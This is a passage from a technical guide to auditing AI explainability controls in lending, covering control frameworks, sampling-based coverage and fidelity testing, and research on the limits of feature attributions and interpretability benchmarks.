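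An organisation that wants an outside standard for its explainability control could use the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, comes with audit guidelines, a 320-item questionnaire and a mapping to the EU AI Act, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026).

Two of the controls concern explainability. Under GRC-13 (Explainability Requirement), an organisation decides how explainable its AI services need to be. Under GRC-14 (Explainability Evaluation), it evaluates how explainable they are and discloses any limitations and exceptions. The audit steps vary with the organisation's role.

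The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) lists the audit steps for companies that develop models. Under GRC-14, the auditor checks that the provider has defined its explainability requirements and has a standard process for evaluating models before release. The auditor also checks that the provider discloses limitations, documents each model's degree of explainability, and supplies explanations that non-technical users can interpret. No step requires a measured fidelity score. The examples of an evaluation process are SHAP, LIME and feature attribution, which produce explanations but don't test them, so a provider could probably satisfy the auditor by showing that it runs SHAP.

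The steps for the other four roles don't require a fidelity score either:

- Under *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), the auditor checks that the provider has evaluated and documented the degree of explainability of each AI service in its application.
- Under *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)*, which covers companies that combine several AI components, the auditor looks for requirements for each component and an assessment of the whole service.
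- Under *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)*, the auditor checks that the provider offers customers tools for evaluating the explainability of the models they run.
- Under *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, the auditor looks for an evaluation before deployment and checks that end users, such as case workers, have reviewed the explanations for clarity.

The review by end users is a test of plausibility, not fidelity.

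Some of these steps in effect check system coverage, because the auditor looks for documentation of every model, service or deployed system. No GRC-14 step has the auditor count decisions, deliveries or complete notices. A lender could therefore pass even if it sent no notices to a broker's customers, or if it sorted SHAP values by absolute size and so told applicants that their clean mortgage records counted against them.

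The exceptions in GRC-14 could also shrink the denominator. Examples include low-risk outputs and, for AI customers, decisions with a human in the loop. If a lender treated every refusal that a loan officer had reviewed as an exception, its figures would omit those refusals, although Regulation B still requires a notice for each. An auditor should ask how many decisions the exceptions remove.

The Alliance's advice on setting up the controls is no more specific about fidelity. Under GRC-13, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* recommends documenting "interpretability metrics" but names none. It also recommends evaluating explanations for clarity, consistency and fairness. For the control on bias, the same document names three metrics, including demographic parity and equalized odds. This difference may be because there is no agreed metric for fidelity.

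Other parts of the matrix offer better templates for a coverage audit. Under AIS-04, a control on secure development, the auditor of a model provider obtains a complete inventory of the models developed or modified during the audit period and checks it against training logs, model repositories and deployment records. The same procedure would work for refusals. Another control, A&A-05, has the auditor determine whether technical audits such as "model explainability tests" are formalised and documented, but it doesn't specify what they should measure.

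The matrix is also meant mainly for generative AI, so it may not suit a credit-scoring model. The guidelines let auditors adapt the procedures using their professional judgement, so an auditor could add a fidelity score and a count of refusals. But an organisation that reports only that it passed GRC-14 has shown neither that its explanations are accurate nor that people received them.

### Governance tools that rely on SHAP and LIME

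Like the AI Controls Matrix, other AI governance tools name SHAP and LIME. In *Risky Analysis*, a report for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed guidance, questionnaires, software and other tools that governments and international bodies publish for managing AI. Six national government tools mentioned SHAP, LIME or both, and 12 items in one international organisation's catalogue recommended at least one of them. More than 38 percent of the tools reviewed mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers had found problematic. In their case studies, Kaye and Dixon criticise SHAP, LIME and the use of the four-fifths rule, a US hiring rule, as a general test of fairness.

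Besides the weakness of linear approximations, Kaye and Dixon point out that LIME samples randomly, so it can give a different explanation each time it runs on the same case. They also cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools couldn't accurately describe what SHAP values meant.

The 38 percent figure needs care because it counts tools that merely mentioned one of the measures the same as tools that relied on one. In credit, signed SHAP values did far better than LIME on the complex models that Blattner and Spiess tested, so treating the two methods as equally faulty goes too far. These results support the narrower conclusion that naming a method in a control document is no substitute for testing it on the organisation's own model.

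### Published audits of transparency duties

No published audit appears to measure what share of an organisation's AI decisions came with an explanation. The closest examples cover only part of this question or a different duty.

The most relevant example is the examinations of car lenders described in the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025). Examiners reviewed how the lenders chose the reasons in their adverse action notices when a refusal depended on a model's score. Some models used more than a thousand variables. The examiners found that the lenders had not checked whether their methods for selecting reasons produced accurate results, and directed them to test those methods. The lenders updated their policies and submitted reports on their testing, which the examiners were still reviewing when the bureau published its findings in January 2025.

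This finding concerns fidelity testing rather than coverage, because the examiners objected to how the lenders chose their reasons. The bureau doesn't say how many applicants received no notice, how many lenders or notices it examined, or what share of the reasons were wrong. To protect lenders' identities, the CFPB uses the plural even when a finding concerns only one institution, so the problem may have been common or confined to a single company. The bureau cited Circular 2022-03, which it has since withdrawn, in stating that lenders must be able to validate their explanation methods.

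Two other audits produced numbers about notices and bias audits, not explanations. Both examined New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion but doesn't require employers to tell candidates why they were rejected. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that employers using these tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results publicly and notify candidates about the tools.

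The first audit, *Null Compliance* (2024), was an academic study by Wright and colleagues in which 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found bias audits from 18 (4.6 percent) and notices from 13 (3.3 percent). But 391 is the wrong denominator for measuring compliance, because the law applies only to employers that use a covered tool, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs qualifies. Coverage was 90 percent if 20 of the 391 used a covered tool, including the 18 that posted audits, but only 9 percent if 200 did. Wright and colleagues couldn't tell which was closer, so they didn't treat a missing audit as a violation.

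The second was an audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025. It evaluated how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed. The department had found one. One company could account for several instances, so the count doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies were potentially non-compliant.

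The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate compliance reviews and problems handling complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The large gap between the two counts suggests that a coverage figure can depend heavily on who reviews the cases, even when the list is short. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI. As with the broker's customers in the lending example, the reviewer has no record that would put those employers on the list.

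New York City has a similar problem with its own systems. City & State (2026) reported in August on another audit by the Comptroller, which found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A spokesperson for the city's technology office responded that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. A longer list is an improvement, but it doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out. If every listed tool had an explainability control, the city could report system coverage of 100 percent without knowing the true figure.

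## Carrying out the audit and judging the control

An auditor can check coverage and fidelity in one procedure. Much of it comes from the standards for auditing company accounts, since financial auditors also have to use records and samples to decide whether a control works. For a lender's refusals over one year, the steps are:

1. Build a list of all refusals from a source other than the explanation log.
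2. Match the list against the log, case by case.
3. Measure coverage for each system and each group of applicants.
4. Draw a random sample of the refusals that have an explanation.
5. Reperform each sampled explanation, which means regenerating it from the stored input and model version to see whether it comes out the same.
6. Run the chosen fidelity test on each one.
7. Compare each explanation with the notice that the applicant received.

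### Design and operation

The auditor first needs to know how the control is meant to work. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing listed companies' controls over financial reporting, distinguishes a control's design from its operation. A design deficiency exists if a necessary control is missing, or if the control wouldn't meet its objective even if it ran as intended. An operating deficiency exists if a well-designed control doesn't run as intended, or if the person running it lacks the necessary authority or competence.

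Suppose a lender's software sorts SHAP values by absolute size, so that some notices list factors that helped the applicant. The software works as built, so the fault is in the design. If the software sorts the values correctly but crashed for three weeks in July, the fault is in the operation. The lender can fix the crash by restarting the software, sending the missing notices and adding an alarm, but to fix the sorting error it has to change the rule and review every notice the software has produced.

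The PCAOB recommends testing design with a walkthrough. The auditor follows one transaction from start to finish, using the same documents and software as the staff, and asks the staff what they are supposed to do at each important point. For a refusal, the walkthrough runs from the application form to the refusal letter. The auditor should do a separate walkthrough for each of online, branch and broker applications, because they may pass through different software. Running the explanation method on a known-answer model also tests design, because it shows whether the method can find the true reason when everything runs properly.

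To test whether the control works in practice, the auditor needs evidence from real cases. The PCAOB ranks the types of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and reperforming the control. Asking staff is never enough by itself. Auditors can't conclude that a control works just because their other checks found no errors. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that the notices are right, since applicants can't see the model.

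If a vendor runs the explanation software, the lender may receive an audit report on the vendor's controls. Under the same standard, a report that describes the controls without testing them provides no evidence that they operate effectively. The lender can also rerun a selection of the vendor's explanations itself.

### Finding refusals without an explanation

The list of refusals must come from outside the explanation log. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, gives a similar example from accounting. To find sales a company failed to record, the auditor starts from shipping documents, not recorded sales.

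A lender's application records serve the same purpose as shipping documents. The auditor takes all the year's applications, removes those that led to a loan on the terms requested and those that the applicant withdrew, and investigates the rest. The auditor can also check the credit bureau's bills, because a lender that paid for someone's credit file probably received an application from that person.

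The auditor should match individual application numbers, not totals. If a lender has 48,000 refusals and 48,000 log entries, 1,440 of the entries could be duplicates, leaving 1,440 refusals with no entry. Log entries that match no refusal also need an explanation. They may be test runs or real refusals missing from the auditor's list.

Suppose the auditor finds that the lender refused 48,000 applications during the year and recorded an explanation for 46,560 of them, or 97 percent. Most of the missing explanations come from one system, which handles applications for store cards:

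| System | Refusals | Explained | Missing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store cards | 4,000 | 2,800 | 1,200 | 70% |
| All others | 44,000 | 43,760 | 240 | 99.5% |
| Total | 48,000 | 46,560 | 1,440 | 97% |

The overall figure looks good only because the store-card system is small. Nearly a third of the people it refused have no recorded explanation.

The auditor should then compare coverage across dates, branches, languages and types of application to find what the 1,200 cases have in common. If they all fall within a few weeks, the software probably broke down. If they occur all year and are all joint applications, the developers may never have built explanations for applications with two names. That would be a design fault, and it would continue until someone changed the software.

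### Drawing the sample and reperforming the explanations

The auditor draws 300 cases at random from the 46,560 refusals that have an explanation. The PCAOB requires that every item have a chance of selection, and recommends a method that can select from the whole period. The lender's staff shouldn't choose the cases or replace awkward ones. If the lender has lost an applicant's input data or deleted the model version, the auditor can't reperform the explanation and, under AS 2315, should ordinarily count the case as a failure.

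To reperform an explanation, the auditor needs the applicant's data as they were on the day of the decision, the version of the model that made it, and the explanation program with its settings and reference values. ICO's *Documentation*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, recommends tracking every model update so that an organisation can explain a past decision using the version that made it. It also recommends an audit trail of who receives explanations and how.

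The auditor should take the model version from the deployment records rather than the explanation log. Suppose the lender installs a new model on 1 March but the explanation program keeps analysing the old one until 20 March. The old version will appear in the log, and an auditor who reruns it will reproduce the logged reasons every time. Only a rerun with the new model, which made the decisions on the applicants refused in that period, will show that the reasons are wrong.

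Some explanation methods use random numbers, so the auditor also has to decide what counts as the same explanation. If the program stored its random seed (the number that determines its random choices), a rerun should match exactly. The explanation could still change with a different seed, so the auditor should also rerun some cases with other seeds. If the first three reasons stay the same in 20 runs, but the fourth is "recent inquiries" 11 times and "length of credit history" nine times, the applicant's fourth reason was largely a matter of chance. The lender should then increase the number of samples the program takes until the fourth reason stops changing.

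A language model may word its explanation differently each time, so the auditor should compare the reasons instead of the wording. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, 2026) recommends treating a generative model's outputs as claims that need validation. It is guidance for COSO, a US body that publishes a widely used framework for internal control. When management relies on a model's outputs as evidence for a control over financial reporting, the organisation should keep the prompt, configuration and model version, and record why it chose the sample. An auditor of explanations needs the same records.

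### What the sample shows

In the example, 285 of the 300 explanations reproduce, and 270 of those also pass the fidelity test. The pass rate is therefore 270/300, or 90 percent. A different random sample would have given a slightly different figure, so the auditor calculates a range:

0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 300) = 0.90 ± 0.034

The true rate is probably between 87 and 93 percent. The 1.96 gives a 95 percent range, meaning that if the auditor drew many samples and calculated a range from each, about 95 percent of those ranges would contain the true rate. The auditor would need four times as many cases to halve the width of the range.

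This 90 percent applies only to refusals that have an explanation. To find the share of all refusals with an explanation that passed, the auditor multiplies it by the coverage:

0.97 × 0.90 = 0.873

About 87 percent of refusals had an explanation that passed. Multiplying both ends of the range by 0.97 gives roughly 84 to 91 percent. The coverage figure adds no sampling error because the auditor counted every refusal.

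About 6,100 refused applicants had no explanation that passed. For 1,440 of them the explanation was missing, and for an estimated 4,660 it existed but failed. A lender that checked only coverage would miss about three quarters of these cases.

Only about 18 of the 300 sampled cases would come from the store-card system, and even if all 18 passed, its true failure rate could be as high as 15 percent. The auditor should draw a separate sample from that system. If 75 percent of store-card explanations pass, compared with 91 percent elsewhere, the overall rate is still 90 percent because store cards account for so few of the explanations. But with 70 percent coverage, only 52.5 percent of people refused a store card would have an explanation that passed.

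Finding no failures in a sample doesn't show that the true failure rate is zero. If 1 percent of the lender's explanations were wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 would contain none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. An auditor who finds no failures in 300 cases can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is no more than about 1 percent, which among 46,560 explanations is about 470 people. The formula for the range doesn't work here, because with no failures it gives a width of zero. Instead, the highest plausible failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

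The PCAOB gives an example with the same arithmetic. If an auditor can tolerate a failure rate of 5 percent and finds no failures in 60 cases, the risk that the true rate is higher is acceptably low. With two failures, the risk may be too high even though the sample rate is only 3.3 percent, because a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer failures about 42 percent of the time if the true rate were exactly 5 percent.

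### Setting the pass mark

The lender needs two pass marks, one for each explanation and one for the control as a whole.

An explanation should beat a random list of reasons. To test this, the auditor can generate 100 random lists of the same length for each refusal and pass the lender's explanation only if it beats at least 95 of them. A program that picked reasons at random would pass only about 5 percent of the time. For a model with hundreds of inputs, the auditor should also compare the named features with closely correlated ones, as Blattner and Spiess did.

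The pass mark for the control should depend on how much harm a wrong reason does. A wrong reason for a film recommendation does almost no harm, but an applicant given a wrong reason for a loan refusal may spend a year fixing the wrong problem. The PCAOB suggests that an auditor who relies mainly on the sample might tolerate a failure rate of 5 percent or less, while one who also has other evidence might accept 10 percent or more. These figures are examples for auditing accounts, so a lender can't simply adopt them.

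Some errors in a notice are also worse than others. Listing the fifth most important factor instead of the fourth does little harm, but leaving out the most important one can make the notice useless. The lender could therefore tolerate errors of any kind in up to 5 percent of notices, but omission of the most important factor in no more than 1 percent. With a sample of 300, it could meet the stricter limit only if the auditor found no such omissions.

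Emett expects organisations to rely increasingly on tolerance ranges like these instead of a single pass or fail. The lender could set separate limits for coverage, reproduction, fidelity and the match with the notice. It should apply the coverage limit to each system separately, or a large system with good coverage will hide a small one with poor coverage.

The lender must set the limits before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a lender that sees a pass rate of 90 percent can easily persuade itself that 90 percent is good enough. It should also set the number of failures it will accept in the sample, where the failure rate has to be below the limit to allow for chance. With 300 cases and a limit of 5 percent, the auditor could accept at most eight failures. Nine would be only 3 percent of the sample, but a control with a true failure rate of 5 percent would produce nine or fewer failures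 more than one time in twenty.

Suppose the lender in the example had set this limit and required at least 99 percent coverage for every system. The control would fail on fidelity, with 30 failures, and on coverage for store cards, though it would pass on coverage for the other systems taken together. The auditor could have stopped the fidelity test at the ninth failure. As the PCAOB notes, it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control doesn't work than to conclude that it does.

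A control can pass without being perfect, but the lender must still correct any wrong notice that the auditor finds. Regulation B requires the lender to give the actual reasons in each case, whatever its overall pass rate.

### Tracing failures to their causes

The number of failures matters less if they all share one cause that the lender can fix. AS 2315 therefore has auditors consider the nature and cause of failures as well as their number.

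Suppose the 15 explanations that didn't reproduce all date from the 19 days in March when the explanation program was analysing the old model. A random sample of 300 from the whole year would contain about 16 cases from those days, so nearly every explanation from that period is probably wrong. The lender should regenerate all of the explanations from that period, about 2,400, instead of correcting only the 15 in the sample. It should also change its release process so that it can't install a new model without updating the explanation program.

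The other 15 failures were explanations that reproduced exactly but failed the fidelity test. The software gave the same wrong answer twice, which suggests a fault in the design. The auditor should check whether these applicants share something that the explanation method handles badly, such as two problems that add to the risk only when they occur together.

The last step, comparing the explanation with the notice, can expose default reasons. Suppose the letter-writing software has no phrase for some features and inserts "insufficient credit history" whenever it finds one of them. The explanation log is correct, but the applicant receives a reason unrelated to the decision. If six of the 270 notices contain a default reason, only 264 of the 300 cases pass every step, and the combined figure falls from 87 to 85 percent.

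An auditor can often detect default reasons by counting. If the same four reasons appear in the same order on 2,000 notices, or become much more common on days when the explanation program was down, the software is probably inserting them automatically. The sample forms in Regulation B make this mistake easier by providing a ready-made checklist. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) reported guidance, since withdrawn, that lenders using AI or complex models often couldn't rely on that checklist.

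### Proof drills between audits

A full audit takes time, so a lender may do one only once a year. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, a March 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, proposes a smaller exercise to repeat regularly. In a proof drill, a team from several departments tries to reconstruct one recent case from the organisation's records within a fixed time. The essay suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work, with the limit depending on the risk.

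The team has to produce a short file with four parts. For a refused loan, they would be:

- **What happened:** the application, the model's score, the decision and any changes by staff, all with times.
- **The system in force:** the model version, its main settings or instructions, and the approval for any important change.
- **What the decision relied on:** the inputs that mattered most and where they came from, such as a particular credit file.
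- **Who was responsible:** the person in charge of review, the checks that took place, monitoring results for the period, and the reasons for any later changes.

Someone outside the team should be able to follow the file from beginning to end. If the team can't produce it in time, there is a gap in the records, though this doesn't prove wrongdoing. The organisation then appoints someone to fix the gap and repeats the drill.

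The file contains much of what an auditor needs to rerun an explanation. The lender could add the explanation program's settings, its reference values and a copy of the notice, then regenerate the reasons as part of the drill.

One case is weak evidence of how common a problem is. If the lender can't reconstruct one refusal in ten, a single drill on a random case has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem, and there is a 28 percent chance that twelve monthly drills will all miss it. Someone outside the team should choose the case from the application records, not the explanation log.

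### When to test again

Under PCAOB rules, an auditor may conclude that a fully automated control is still effective without repeating earlier tests if the control hasn't changed since it was last tested and the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work. But an automated control can depend on tables, data and settings outside the program. The standard gives the example of interest calculations that rely on a table of rates. An explanation program similarly relies on its reference values and on the table that turns features into phrases, so a change to either can make the notices wrong even if the program hasn't changed.

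Emett recommends a new assessment before a significant change affects operations, including changes by a vendor. In one of the guidance's illustrative cases, a vendor's update to text-recognition software made a contract-reading tool less accurate. The team detected the problem through quarterly monitoring and went back to the old version within 24 hours. A lender whose vendor updates its software without notice could rerun the same set of previously refused applications every week and investigate any change in the reasons given.

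| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The lender retrains or replaces the model | Reperformance and fidelity, on refusals by the new version |
| The lender changes the explanation program, its reference values or the standard phrases | Fidelity, and the match between explanations and notices |
| The lender adds a product, a sales channel or another AI system | The list of refusals, coverage and a walkthrough |
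| A vendor updates its software | Every step that uses the software |
| The mix of applicants changes markedly | Fidelity, on recent refusals |
| A proof drill fails, or complaints about reasons rise | The step that seems to have failed, on a larger sample |
| The lender fixes a failure | The test that found it, on new cases |

Even if none of these events occurs, the lender should repeat the full audit from time to time, since someone may have made a change without recording it.

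The Cloud Security Alliance also has auditors check that providers retest models after fixing a problem. The new test should use a fresh sample. If the lender corrects its software until the 30 failed explanations pass, it has shown only that those 30 are fixed. The other 4,600 or so that the sample represented may still be wrong.

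## What remains unproved when both checks pass

Suppose the lender fixes its software and passes the audit on a fresh sample. Nearly every refused applicant now gets a notice on time, and the reasons in the notices pass the fidelity test. The explanations could still be wrong in ways that the test can't detect, or they could be accurate but explain less than readers assume.

### Same decisions, different mechanism

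Fidelity tests compare an explanation with a model's outputs, but two models can reach the same outputs in different ways. One credit model might check for problems, refusing anyone with missed payments or high balances and approving everyone else. Another might check for a clean record, approving anyone with neither problem and refusing everyone else. The two models make the same decision about every possible applicant, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

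If two models make the same decision on every possible application, differences in how they work don't matter to a refused applicant, because any change to the application has the same effect under both. The differences are more serious if the models agree only on the applications in the test. One model might ignore postcodes, while the other counts some postcodes against applicants under 21. If the test includes nobody under 21, the same explanations will pass for both. The main argument for examining how a model works internally is that someone might find such a rule before it affected anyone.

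*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps in the explanation also match the model's own. The distinction matters to a lender that explains a complex model using a simpler copy because, as Dembinsky and colleagues point out, the copy can predict about as well without using the same reasoning. They describe a check that compares the features an explanation method ranks highest in each model, but the check works only if the method is right about both models.

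Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the model's own steps. They often look for a circuit, a small set of a network's parts and connections that carries out one task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods for doing this in language models. The tester keeps the signals inside a proposed circuit and replaces those outside it with signals from a different input. The score depends on how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

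recovered share = (preference with the circuit − preference with nothing kept) / (preference of the whole model − preference with nothing kept)

One of the benchmark's two main measures averages the distance between this share and 1 over circuits of different sizes, so a perfect score is zero. In one task, GPT-2 has to work out which of two people in a sentence received something. On this task, random circuits scored 0.75, and EAP-IG-inputs, the best method overall, scored 0.03.

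That score still measures behaviour. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a known circuit. On that model, the same method scored only 0.71 at distinguishing the circuit's connections from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The highest score was 0.81. A method can therefore reproduce one model's behaviour almost perfectly but be only moderately good at finding the right connections in another.

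The benchmark's second part tests whether a model stores a particular intermediate result. For example, a model adding 17 and 25 might carry a 1. The tester replaces the supposed carry with the 0 carried in 30 + 47, and the model should then answer 32 instead of 42. With DAS, the best method overall in this part, the swap worked 65 percent of the time in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B and 35 percent of the time in the best layer of Gemma 2 2B. Either the models often add in some other way or the method failed to find the carry.

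Few teams have entered the benchmark's competition. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report eight methods from three teams for finding circuits and two from one team for finding intermediate results, with notable gains in both parts. The leaderboard stayed open, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used the benchmark to check a new method. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) proposes a benchmark for the next step, in which an AI agent explains what a circuit does. That benchmark relies on models whose circuits are already known, and ordinary language models don't meet that condition.

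The worse of two circuits can get the higher score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that four automated methods had found in ordinary language models. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the usual score was higher for the circuit that agreed less often with the whole model on new prompts. The average loss of agreement was small, at 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points.

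Geng and colleagues suspected that replacing the signals outside a circuit disturbs the parts inside it. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 wrongly ranked pairs of circuits. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, which made a success easier to find, but counted only those that also worked on new prompts. They still judged which circuit was better by agreement in behaviour, which can't establish which circuit the model really uses.

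There may be no single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true. Many circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. When intermediate results were swapped to test two rival algorithms, both passed without error.

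Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply, which is to accept any explanation that correctly predicts what the model will do and how to change it. This is probably enough for an adverse action notice, since Regulation B requires lenders to disclose which factors they considered, not how the software combined them. But the explanation still needs testing on the kinds of applicants the model will assess, including uncommon ones. An employer that wants to know whether a screening model would behave differently in an untested situation has more reason to want an explanation of the model's actual mechanism, and benchmarks can't yet confirm that an explanation has identified it.

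### Questions that feature attributions can't settle

People often infer more from a feature attribution than the lender has tested. If card utilisation has an attribution of +20 points, an applicant may conclude that using slightly less credit would lower the estimated risk. The table shows two models for which the same attribution has opposite implications.

| Utilisation | Risk under model A | Risk under model B |
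|---|---|---|
| 10% (reference value) | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 25% | 35% |
| 50% (the applicant) | 30% | 30% |

If utilisation is the only feature, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both assign it the difference between the applicant's risk and the reference risk, which is 20 points in both models. But cutting utilisation to 40 percent lowers the risk by 5 points in model A and raises it by 5 points in model B.

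Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general under three conditions:

- The explanation method is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions always pass the completeness check on their total. Linear means that if the model is a plain sum of separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.
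- The type of model is flexible enough to combine the local behaviour in question with different straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are.
- Some reference values lie outside the range that the question is about, as 10 percent does here.

Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model behaves in one way or another near the applicant, such as rising or falling. The sensitivity is the worst-case chance of recognising the first behaviour, and the specificity is the worst-case chance of recognising the second. The theorem states that

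sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The same limit applies to testing whether the output depends on a feature at all, so the model may still use a feature whose attribution is zero.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and a typical model might be easier, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

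Blattner and Spiess found in their credit study that improving the features named by signed SHAP lowered the predicted risk on average. This seems to conflict with these results, but they changed only the four features with the largest attributions, while Bilodeau and colleagues averaged over all the numerical features. SHAP could also work well on a particular model without contradicting the theorem, but this can't be assumed without a test. The theorem's stated conditions don't cover credit models made of decision trees, whose scores change in steps, but two such models could easily have the scores in the table.

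A tester can answer the same questions by running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for finding out whether an output depends on a feature:

chance of detecting an effect = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is how far the tester moves the feature, L is the model's maximum slope, and n is the number of runs. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, each run has at least a 40 percent chance of exposing the effect, so five runs have at least a 92 percent chance. The test has no false positives. For ten features that may matter only in combination, the same standard takes roughly 20,000 runs, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features.

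A tree model's score jumps, so its steepness has no limit and the formula doesn't apply. However, the lender can list the thresholds at which the trees split on a feature and run the application once with a value between each neighbouring pair. This shows exactly how the score depends on that one feature for that applicant. Testing combinations of features still takes many more runs, which is another reason to group related features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that one group of correlated features is enough to make attributions to individual features fail, even for very simple functions, and that attributions to whole groups can succeed in such cases.

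### Equally accurate models with different explanations

A lender usually trains several models before choosing one. If two are about equally accurate but rely on different features, the choice between them also determines what many applicants will read in their notices.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, examined explanations across such sets of models. They trained 85 models from six families on California house prices and another 85 on ratings of red wine. They kept those with an error within 15 percent of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. They checked whether SHAP and LIME explanations met five expectations that can be tested without knowing the correct explanation. The table shows how often the explanations failed, in percent.

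| Expectation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom one | 6 | 6 | 26 | 20 |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions the same way | 1 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76 | 72 | 66 | Too few cases |
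| Changing a feature with almost no attribution has little effect | 33 | 30 | 28 | 26 |
| The top two attributions are in the same ratio as the features' effects | 51 | 33 | 70 | 69 |

The most important feature seldom differed between the two models in a pair. With SHAP it differed in 10 percent of cases for houses and 12 percent for wine, and with LIME in 3 percent and less than 1 percent. But the third row shows that when the explanations differed, the models' behaviour usually didn't differ in a corresponding way. Spieker and colleagues suggest that many of the differences came from the explanation method. LIME's low percentages are also hard to interpret, because one feature may really dominate, or LIME may smooth over differences between the models.

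Some failures may come from the test rather than the explanation, since changing one feature at a time can miss its interactions with others. The datasets are also small, with 8 and 11 features, and all 16 house-price models were versions of boosted trees. A lender with hundreds of overlapping features has many more ways to build an accurate model, so its candidate models may well disagree more often.

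None of this makes a notice inaccurate. If one model would refuse an applicant mainly for card balances and another mainly for missed payments, each explanation can be faithful to its own model, and Regulation B concerns the model the lender used. Treating the stated reason as a fact about why people default would be a mistake. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the same argument about science. Even when a model predicts a phenomenon perfectly and an explanation describes the model correctly, the phenomenon may work in some other way.

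A lender can find out how much its choice of model matters by explaining the same refusals with its second-choice model. If the main reasons often change, the lender should be able to say why it chose one model over the other.

### Explanations that point to the right place

Reviewers like explanations that match what an expert would look at. In medical imaging, they can measure the match by checking whether a heat map falls on the diseased area, which researchers call localisation.

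Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested whether better localisation brings better fidelity. They trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients, on which radiologists had outlined the tumours. Half of the networks had ordinary training, while the other half were also trained to keep their GradCAM heat maps consistent when an image was cropped or flipped.

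| Measure | Better result | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest point falls inside the tumour | Higher | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the heat map inside the tumour | Higher | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion score | Higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score | Lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF, which removes whole regions | Higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heat maps moved towards the tumours, but one fidelity score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The changes in the insertion and deletion scores were no larger than the usual variation between groups of patients. The study therefore found no consistent gain in fidelity, but this does not show that there was none. The study also covers only one dataset, one type of network and one explanation method.

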